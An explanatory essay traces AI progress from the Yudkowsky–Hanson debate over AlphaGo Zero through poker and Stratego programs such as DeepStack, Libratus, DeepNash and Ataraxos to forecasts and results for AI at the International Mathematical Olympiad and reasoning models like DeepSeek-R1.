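Readers of DeepMind's paper were struck by how simple the new program was. A blog summary that shares the paper's title, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), called this simplicity the really surprising part. Within days of publication, Yudkowsky took it as evidence in his long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast a single AI project could pull ahead of everyone else.

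According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson thought that AI would advance mainly by accumulating knowledge and specialised components from many companies, and that a system's basic design mattered less. But AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It was also simpler than its predecessor and had been built by one laboratory. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

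Hanson answered that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He agreed that design matters a lot in a simple tool for a simple task. But in his experience, most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more than the design. He also thought that progress averaged over all fields was still slow, even though it had been fast in Go.

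The replications support Yudkowsky on one point and Hanson on another. In Wu's tests, Go-specific techniques were worth a factor of about 2.6 in training compute, far less than one would expect if strength came mainly from expert knowledge. But DeepMind did not stay ahead on its own for long. Yudkowsky had suggested that outsiders might be unable to build such a program because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise, and within about two years Facebook, a group of volunteers and an employee of a trading firm had each built one. He also described AlphaGo Zero as using four TPUs and learning in three days, but the four TPUs were for playing matches, and training took far more hardware.

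His description of the speed is more accurate. From October 2015 to October 2017, DeepMind's programs gained about 2,040 points, or 85 a month, five times the long-run rate that Christiano estimated for Go. But the gains slowed from roughly 110 points a month between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee to 76 a month afterwards. These ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they are a poor guide to how many more handicap stones a human would need.

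Hanson said the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems with broad abilities, and that one narrow program could not provide it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a later comment under Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had begun to provide it. These OpenAI language models used a simple standard design and a great deal of compute, and he noted that they beat many specialised programs at tasks for which they had no specific training.

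## Poker and Stratego, where the theory of search was incomplete

In backgammon, chess, Go and Hex, both players see the whole position. Poker players hide their cards, and Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces. In games with hidden information, a program can have the correct value of every position and still choose badly. AlphaGo Zero's training cycle, in which a network learns to imitate its own search, would therefore have been unreliable in these games, however fast the computer. Researchers first had to work out what a search should calculate.

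### Why a position has no fixed value

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes 1 point from the loser, or 2 points if either player chose Scissors. The best strategy is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Against this strategy, Rock earns 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0 on average, and Paper and Scissors also average 0.

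Suppose the first player writes down a choice in secret before the second player chooses. A program that searches one move ahead for the first player reaches three positions, and a perfect value network would rate each of them at 0. The program cannot work out the 40/40/20 mix from these values. If it always plays Rock, its opponent can win a point every round by playing Paper. If it plays all three equally often, an opponent who always plays Rock wins an average of a third of a point per round. Searching to the end of the game does not help either. Minimax search treats the opponent as seeing each move before replying, so it rates Rock at −1 and the other two at −2, and the program always plays Rock.

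The three zeros are correct only if the second player sticks to 40/40/20 whatever the first player does. Poker has the same difficulty. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, your opponent bets 100, and your hand beats only a bluff. If you call, you win 200 chips when the bet is a bluff and lose 100 when it isn't. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling breaks even. If half are, it gains 50 chips on average, and if none are, it loses 100. Your cards, the shared cards and the bets are the same in each case, but the value of calling changes with how often your opponent would have made this bet with other hands.

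### Counterfactual regret

A safe way to play such games is to aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which approaches an equilibrium through self-play. After each round, the program calculates how much better or worse it would have done with each of the other actions. An action's regret is the sum of these differences over all rounds. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

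Suppose it plays Rock in the first round and its opponent plays Paper, so it loses a point. Paper would have drawn and Scissors would have won 2, so their regrets are 1 and 3. In the next round, it plays Paper with probability 1/4 and Scissors with probability 3/4. If both players follow this rule, their choices keep shifting, but their average play approaches 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors. The average regret after T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T.

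In a longer game, CFR applies the rule separately at every decision. It measures each regret as if the player had set out to reach that decision, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The 2007 paper proved that keeping all these regrets small keeps the regret for the whole game small.

CFR has to store numbers for every decision point in the game. In 2015, Michael Bowling's group essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. That game has just under 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10^160. If computer capacity doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 730 years.

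Programmers therefore applied CFR to a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical, but the results were poor. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizeable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

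### Re-solving part of a game

An obvious improvement is to wait until play reaches some point and then solve the rest of the hand in more detail. In chess or Go, a program can do this without considering the parts of the game that the players didn't reach. But *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that with hidden cards, the best play can depend on those parts too.

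Suppose that, under the program's old strategy, an opponent who reaches this point gains 2 chips on average with a strong hand and loses 1 with a weak hand. The program finds a new strategy against which the opponent gains 3 with the strong hand and loses 4 with the weak one. If the two hands are equally likely, the program is 1 chip better off on average. But the opponent can now fold the weak hand earlier and reach this point only with the strong one, gaining 3 chips instead of 2.

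In 2014 Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Bowling published a safe method. It looks for a new strategy under which each of the opponent's hands is worth no more to them than its old value, 2 or −1. The opponent then has nothing to gain by changing how they play earlier in the game.

### DeepStack and Libratus

Solving to the end of the hand was still too slow in the early betting rounds. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, solved this by combining safe re-solving with a neural network. For each decision, DeepStack follows these steps:

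1. It retrieves two stored lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold itself, given how it has played so far, and the other gives a ceiling for each hand the opponent could hold.
2. It builds a tree of possible actions, usually to the end of the current betting round and with only a few bet sizes.
3. It runs CFR on this tree, usually for 1,000 iterations. At the edge of the tree, the network estimates what every possible hand is worth to each player.
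4. It chooses an action at random according to the resulting probabilities and updates the lists.

The network's inputs are the shared cards, the size of the pot and the probability of each hand for each player. A similar network for the rock-paper-scissors game would take the first player's mix of choices as an input. Given "always Rock", it would return −1 instead of 0.

Looking only four actions ahead reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and considering only a few bet sizes reduces it to about 10^7. One graphics card could solve a tree of that size in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The proof does not cover the restriction to a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues write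 that no theoretically sound way to use this kind of search in games with hidden information was known before.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used no neural networks. In the first half of a hand, it looked up its moves in a strategy computed in advance. Later, it solved the remaining game to the end, and did so again whenever the opponent made a new bet.

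| Program | Neural network | Opponents | Won per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Computation before play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (late 2016) | Yes | 33 professionals, 44,852 hands | 492 ± 220 | 1.5 million core-hours and half a GPU-year |
| Libratus (January 2017) | No | 4 specialists in this form of poker | 147 ± 77 | Millions of core-hours |

(A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.)

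Libratus's smaller margin is probably more impressive. Brown and colleagues note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. They had built Libratus, so they had an interest in the comparison, but only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents completed the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack clearly beat ten of these 11, and its narrow lead over the other could have been luck.

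A test of exploitability provides better evidence for DeepStack. A program that knew its opponents' exact strategies won more than 3 big blinds per hand from leading programs of the older kind, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, the same program lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand. A more thorough attack might still have found a weakness.

### What sound search was worth

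In 2018 Brown and colleagues built Modicum, a program that needed only 700 core-hours of preparation and could play on a four-core processor. At the edge of its search tree, Modicum gives each position several values, one for each of a few ways the opponent might play the rest of the hand. The opponent then picks the best one for them, but has to make the same choice in all positions they can't tell apart. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the choices could be "always Rock", "always Paper" and "always Scissors", and the first player's best answer would be the correct 40/40/20 mix.

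They compared Modicum with simpler versions of itself in matches against two earlier champion programs.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| No search during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, unsound search accounted for 47 of the 63 points gained, so a programmer who ignored the theory would still have made most of the progress. But both opponents played from fixed tables and could not adapt. Brown and colleagues also tested search in a smaller poker game, where they could calculate exploitability. Search with a single value did worse there than rounding an unfamiliar bet to the nearest familiar one without searching. With 16 values, search did almost as well as preparing for that bet in advance.

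Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus and did not play professionals, so its low cost is not quite comparable to that of Libratus. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, plays poker with more than two players and also cost far less to build than Libratus.

### DeepNash

The methods developed for poker do not work in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. A poker program can keep a separate value for each of the 1,326 hands an opponent might hold, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to list.

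DeepMind's program DeepNash therefore did almost no searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that it learned through self-play, and that a two-step check for obvious mistakes changed fewer than 1.5% of its turns in matches against people. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle when information is hidden. One side learns to play Rock, the other switches to Paper, the first switches to Scissors, and so on. DeepNash's training penalised moving away from a reference strategy, which made learning settle. The resulting strategy then became the new reference, and the process was repeated.

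Perolat and colleagues show how this works in matching pennies. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Both should choose heads half the time. Training started with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads. The first round settled at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other, and further rounds brought both closer to 50%. The method provably reaches an equilibrium in small games like this one, but Perolat and colleagues could not check directly whether it did so in Stratego.

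In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in its rankings. The site's owner, Thorsten Jungblut, said that many players had thought no AI would ever seriously compete with them. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said he had never heard of a program close to the level needed to beat an experienced player. These are the only specialist expectations cited here, and they are weak evidence because both men were speaking after DeepNash's success, in DeepMind's own paper, and de Boer had worked on the program.

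### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, a program that combines self-play with search. It beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could have repeatedly exploited any weakness he found.

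| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost, partly from what one of its developers remembered. They also point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, so DeepNash's third place there was weaker evidence of its strength than it seemed. DeepMind declined a match between the two programs because DeepNash's code no longer worked.

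To search, Ataraxos uses a neural network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces and draws a sample of likely arrangements, so it never has to list all 10^33 possible ones. It plays each candidate move forward from these positions for up to 40 turns and averages the network's estimates of the results. It then shifts its usual move probabilities slightly toward the moves that did best, as if the search were one more step of training.

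The size of the search's adjustment to the network's choices is critical. The network alone had a rating of 2095, and search raised it to 2218. When the team removed the penalty that kept this adjustment small, the rating fell to 1733. The search had become too good at beating the program's own network and did badly against other opponents.

Most of Ataraxos's strength probably came from training. By the Elo formula, the 123 points that search added would raise an even score to 67%, but Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer. Ratings are a rough guide in Stratego, but the team also tested a version for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. Without search, that version won its series against each of three top players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 games to 14 with 5 draws.

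Ataraxos trained more steadily than earlier programs because the team reduced the penalty for straying from a simple reference strategy and the size of each training step at the same time. Its training took about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash's and about a five-hundredth of the money, so each game cost about a seventeenth as much. Part of that saving came from engineering, including a simulator that ran entirely on graphics processors and updated millions of positions a second.

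### Whether theory or hardware set the dates

For no-limit poker, theory seems to have mattered more. If speed doubles every 18 months, computers in 2010 were about 40 times slower than in 2018, and Modicum's preparation would have taken about 28,000 core-hours on 2010 hardware, compared with the 250,000 Slumbot used. Playing at Modicum's normal speed would have required about 160 cores, far fewer than the 3,200 MoGo had used for Go in 2008. A university could therefore have run a program like Modicum soon after 2010 if its researchers had known how. Some of that knowledge came from large experiments, though. Libratus needed millions of core-hours because Brown and Sandholm did not yet have a way to search early in a hand with little compute.

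Deep learning does not explain the timing either, since Libratus succeeded without it. The Libratus and DeepStack teams independently developed similar methods within months of each other, which suggests that by 2016 anyone who knew the earlier work well could have taken the remaining steps.

In Stratego, by the same 18-month rule, Ataraxos's $8,000 cost would have been about $320,000 in 2017, far less than DeepMind later spent on DeepNash. Older chips might have run the program less efficiently, but the gap is large enough to allow for that. DeepMind lacked a better way to train and search. Sokota and several colleagues published the basis of Ataraxos's training method in 2023 and of its search method in 2024.

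A similar result has since appeared in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program, trained in seven days on four graphics processors, that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack.

Someone who followed the theory would have had little warning of these results. Safe re-solving was published about two years before DeepStack played the professionals, and Ataraxos's search method was published about one year before Ataraxos beat Niemeijer.

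## Olympiad mathematics and reasoning language models

Most predictions about Go survive only as remarks to reporters. For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), forecasters wrote down probabilities years ahead, and one also wrote what he would conclude if he lost. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who get three problems a day for two days and four and a half hours each day to solve them. Each proof earns up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About a tenth of contestants win gold.

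### Probabilities on record

After their argument over AlphaGo, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle within a few years. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, as determined by a fixed rule, in at least one of those years.

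Christiano had almost no trend to extend, so he looked up old problems and medal thresholds. He then raised his estimate because the problems vary in difficulty from year to year, four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and a program would have four chances to get an easy set. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad thought gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points in the 2015 contest while being far from able to solve the last problem, on combinatorics (counting and arranging things).

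Something similar happened ten years later, in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points from five solved problems. Both failed to solve the last problem, which was again in combinatorics. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

His forecast about the hardest problem narrowly held up. Under the rule, the hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when a DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3.

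One way to score such forecasts is to measure the surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50% scores 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
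| Domain experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Traders on Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 1.2 |

Yudkowsky scored one bit better than Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored better by log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Both thought the event unlikely, so the result doesn't reflect well on either forecast. But a single event can't show that Christiano's 8% was a bad estimate, since events with that probability happen about one time in twelve.

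The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including domain experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on the IMO and three tests of language models. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups expected too little progress. The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions then settled, but did much worse on AI. However, the four AI results all depended on progress in language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

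Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, were more optimistic than either bettor from the start. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% and called the trade a steal. Others pointed out that few people want to tie up their money for years to correct a wrong price, so the early prices may be unreliable. By 12 July 2025, a week before OpenAI's announcement, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%, and it jumped to 93% on the news.

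In October 2024, Metaculus users' median forecast for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028. Nvidia reached the gold threshold with openly published models in July 2026, although a rule that the system must be public before the contest might exclude it. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* concerned large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to continue text. The median forecast in spring 2024 was November 2025, and researchers reported gold-level results with such models a few months before that date.

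The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) for the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, was also late November 2025, but the question resolved on 3 February. These dates are much closer than the probabilities from 2022 would suggest. By then, forecasters had new evidence from a DeepMind system that came within a point of gold in July 2024.

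### AlphaProof

The 2024 system was AlphaProof, which DeepMind ran alongside AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program. AlphaProof applied the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns from its own search, to proofs in Lean. Lean is a formal language for mathematics, and its checker tests every step of a proof, so a wrong one cannot pass. Hubert and colleagues described the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in November 2025.

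1. **Translation.** A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove it.
2. **Proposing steps.** A position is a list of what remains to be proved, and a move is a short piece of Lean code called a tactic. Since nobody can list all possible tactics, the network writes a few candidates. It also estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
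3. **Search.** A tree search tries the tactics, sends more effort to the promising ones, and continues until Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.
4. **Training.** The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that the search finds, and then guides the next round of searches.

When a tactic splits a problem into parts, AlphaProof's search resembles minimax. Every part needs a proof, so AlphaProof scores the tactic by its hardest part, which takes the place of an opponent's best reply. Suppose, with invented estimates, that the problem is to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. One tactic treats odd and even n separately, and the network estimates that these cases need 2 and 3 more steps. Another starts an induction, whose two parts are estimated to need 1 and 5. AlphaProof compares 3 with 5 and ranks the first tactic higher.

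For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. A language model generated a large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and the network trained on the ones it could solve until it could prove the original. The equivalent in Go would be a program that paused mid-game to train on similar positions.

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the score of 28 was one point below the gold cutoff. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved, but it needed up to three days for a problem, while students have four and a half hours for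 three problems.

Hubert and colleagues put the main training at about 80,000 TPU-days, or roughly 220 TPU-years, compared with the 41 TPU-years AlphaZero used for Go. The comparison is rough because the chips were of different generations. Training on variants took hundreds more TPU-days for each hard problem.

Few people could have predicted that score, but the method had already been published. In 2022, Meta's researchers published HyperTree Proof Search, a prover with an AlphaZero-like search over tactics. Christiano wrote in the same year that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He also said a silver or bronze medal wouldn't surprise him, and put the chance of one at perhaps 20%. In Lean, as in Go, a specialist could have identified the approach well before anyone knew how much computation it would take.

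### Gold medals in ordinary language

One year later, the leading systems did not use Lean. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), OpenAI's and Google's results were the first time AI had crossed the gold threshold. The Express Tribune reported that Google's model worked entirely in natural language and within the official time limit. Nobody translated the problems by hand either, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought this made the result much more impressive than the 2024 silver.

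OpenAI's model worked under the same conditions. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model had no tools or internet access. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said the method was not a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

Google's score is better established than OpenAI's. The official committee graded Google's proofs, whereas OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points in a statement that Dawn (2025) quotes from Google. The official process matters most for incomplete proofs. Chen (2025), who helped grade both contests, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that before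 the exam the organisers fix a marking scheme that sets how many points each kind of progress is worth. OpenAI claimed five complete proofs and published them, so other mathematicians could check them without the scheme.

Outsiders could not check how the models had produced these proofs. According to The Sizzle, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate" the methods. Neither company published how much computation its model used, so the 2025 results show that the time had fallen from days to hours since AlphaProof, but not whether the computation had also fallen.

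The public also had little warning that summer. In the week of the contest, the MathArena project tested publicly available models on the new problems. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points out of 42, below the bronze threshold. Soon afterwards Huang and Yang reported solving five of the six problems with the same model by making it check and revise its proofs repeatedly. Moshkov and colleagues cite this as showing that public models could reach gold level. If both results are right, much of the gap between 13 points and gold came from how people used the model.

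Christiano had said in 2022 that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. His reason for the second change was that a gold medal would show progress depending on engineering effort and on what people happened to work on, rather than on the steady growth of machine learning. He noted that few people had invested in theorem proving. But the gold medals came from general language models at two of the richest AI laboratories, so they support the second change less than a medal won by a small theorem-proving project would have.

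### The expected tree search

Both gold-winning models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Before these models appeared, many people expected an advance to come instead from an AlphaZero-like search through a tree of possible thoughts.

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gave the clearest version of the argument. It divided reasoning into intuition, which produces a first guess, and search, which improves the guess with more thinking. It argued that language models could already acquire the intuition. But they wrote each solution from beginning to end and started over if it failed. A search like AlphaZero's would keep the useful partial work, so the author thought there was a lot of room for improvement and made the bet.

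In June 2023 Hassabis told Wired that Google's coming model, Gemini, would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the abilities of language models. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave early experimental support for this kind of combination. It tested GPT-4 on puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of them when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass, and 74% when a program made it propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best.

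A reader of the bet tried a simpler forecast. He rated high-school problems at 1 on a scale of difficulty and IMO problems at 100, and placed GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10. If the tenfold increase continued, GPT-5 would reach 100, which he said felt uncomfortable. OpenAI announced its IMO gold medal less than three weeks before it released GPT-5, but a separate experimental model won it. Two points on a scale that one person made up are hardly a trend, and he was lucky, but his forecast required no theory of how the model would work.

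In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American olympiad team, while o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising with the logarithm of the compute used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering. Jones had found a similar pattern for board games, where longer search could replace training.

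OpenAI did not explain how o1 worked, and people kept guessing that it used tree search. In December 2024, after o1's successor, o3, did well on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, Chollet suggested that o3 searched over chains of reasoning in a way perhaps not too different from AlphaZero's. OpenAI researchers publicly contradicted such guesses, describing o1 as a single language model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length.

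### What DeepSeek tried

The first detailed public account came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its training method is simple enough to work through. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training rule then raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to

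advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rule makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a right answer more probable, including tokens in sentences that didn't help reach the answer.

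The method that worked for language models is close to the first AlphaGo's self-play rule, which AlphaGo Zero later replaced with imitation of a tree search.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so the problems have to suit the model's level. For their own training in 2026, Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that their model solved in one, two or three out of four attempts.

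In DeepSeek's experiment, a model that started without any examples of long reasoning raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Without being shown how, it began to check its work, find mistakes and try other approaches, because answers produced this way were right more often.

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. The model divided its reasoning into marked steps, which served as the moves in the search. A value model, trained in advance, guided the search to an answer, and DeepSeek then trained both models on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. AlphaGo Zero used the same basic cycle, but here it did not keep improving the models as it had in Go. The report gives two reasons.

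When DeepSeek tried tree search with its language model, there were too many possible continuations to search. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can take some 10^5,100 forms, compared with about 10^360 possible games of Go. The team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck with poor solutions.

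The search depends at every step on a value model's estimate of how promising the unfinished answer is. DeepSeek's team found it hard to train a model to make such fine distinctions, and without reliable estimates its cycle could not make progress.

The second reason is probably the more important. A policy network can handle a huge number of possible moves by ignoring most of them, as AlphaGo's did. But a search favours the steps that the value model rates highest, including those it overrates. Suppose the value model badly overrates 5% of wrong steps. If the search considers 4 wrong steps, the chance that the model overrates at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 64 wrong steps it is 96%. In Go the final score eventually exposes an overrated move, and in Lean the checker rejects a false proof. Reasoning written in ordinary text has no such check until someone checks the final answer, and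 even a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

Half-written text is also harder to evaluate than a board position. A move in Go is permanent, but a model can correct a false statement several paragraphs after writing it. The value of an unfinished solution therefore depends on how well the model catches its mistakes, which changes during training. A long chain of reasoning already contains a kind of search, since the model tries an idea, abandons it and tries another within the same text, without needing a separate program to decide where to branch.

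DeepSeek's report says that tree search can help a finished model reason during use if it is paired with a good value model. Microsoft's rStar-Math, published two weeks earlier, had used tree search successfully by writing each step partly in Python and discarding steps whose code failed to run. A model with 7 billion weights solved 53% of AIME problems with this search. But a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning solved about 55% without tree search. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because DeepSeek's small model had learned from a far larger one.

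The expectation was right in formal mathematics. Harmonic's system Aristotle also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean and found them partly through a method related to Monte Carlo tree search.

### Right about thinking time, wrong about the tree

The people who expected an AlphaZero for language predicted both that models would do much better if they used more computation on each answer and that tree search would be the way to use it.

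Noam Brown, who had built Libratus with Sandholm, made the first prediction publicly when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero would have needed about 100,000 times as much training to play as well without search. If researchers could make such methods general, he wrote, the gains for language models might be huge, and people would gladly pay a thousand times more per answer for some questions. OpenAI released o1 fourteen months later.

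The evidence for this prediction came from games, but the prediction also held for language models, which did not use the same search methods. This is not so surprising, since poker and Go programs search in very different ways and both benefit from thinking longer. Jones's results would have led a reader to expect that some training could be traded for thinking, but not to know what form the thinking would take.

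The winner of the $500 bet was right about the date but wrong about the method, as Hsu had been with Go. A forecaster who only wanted to know when an AI would win gold could have ignored the question of method.

The prediction about thinking time did not settle the date either. It was compatible with a gold medal in 2024 or in 2030, because nobody outside the laboratories knew how steeply accuracy would rise. The superforecasters of 2022 might have defended their 2.3% by saying, correctly, that no published system could use an extra hour of computation to write a better proof in ordinary language.

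### Perfect scores in 2026

After the models of 2025 failed to solve Problem 6, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (January 2026) gave about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO. In August the forecaster counted this as decisively achieved, because several systems had perfect scores. The evidence for these scores varies between systems.

| System | Score reported | Who graded it |
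|---|---|---|
| Celia, from Huawei | 42 | IMO graders, according to press reports |
| dots.note-3.0, from Xiaohongshu | 42 | IMO graders, according to the company |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's own test |
| Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic | 42 | Another AI model, with three former medallists reviewing |
| Three Nemotron models, from Nvidia | 30 | IMO graders, according to Nvidia |

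Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce results. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to answer by a deadline, and allowed no human help. The article also reports that Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading.

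The press coverage relies on the companies' announcements. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) states that the organisers graded both systems directly, but cites no organiser. The IMO's president made a statement about Google's score in 2025, but the two perfect scores still lack equally good public evidence. Official graders did mark AI systems that year, since Nvidia reports that they gave its own system 30, a score it had no reason to invent.

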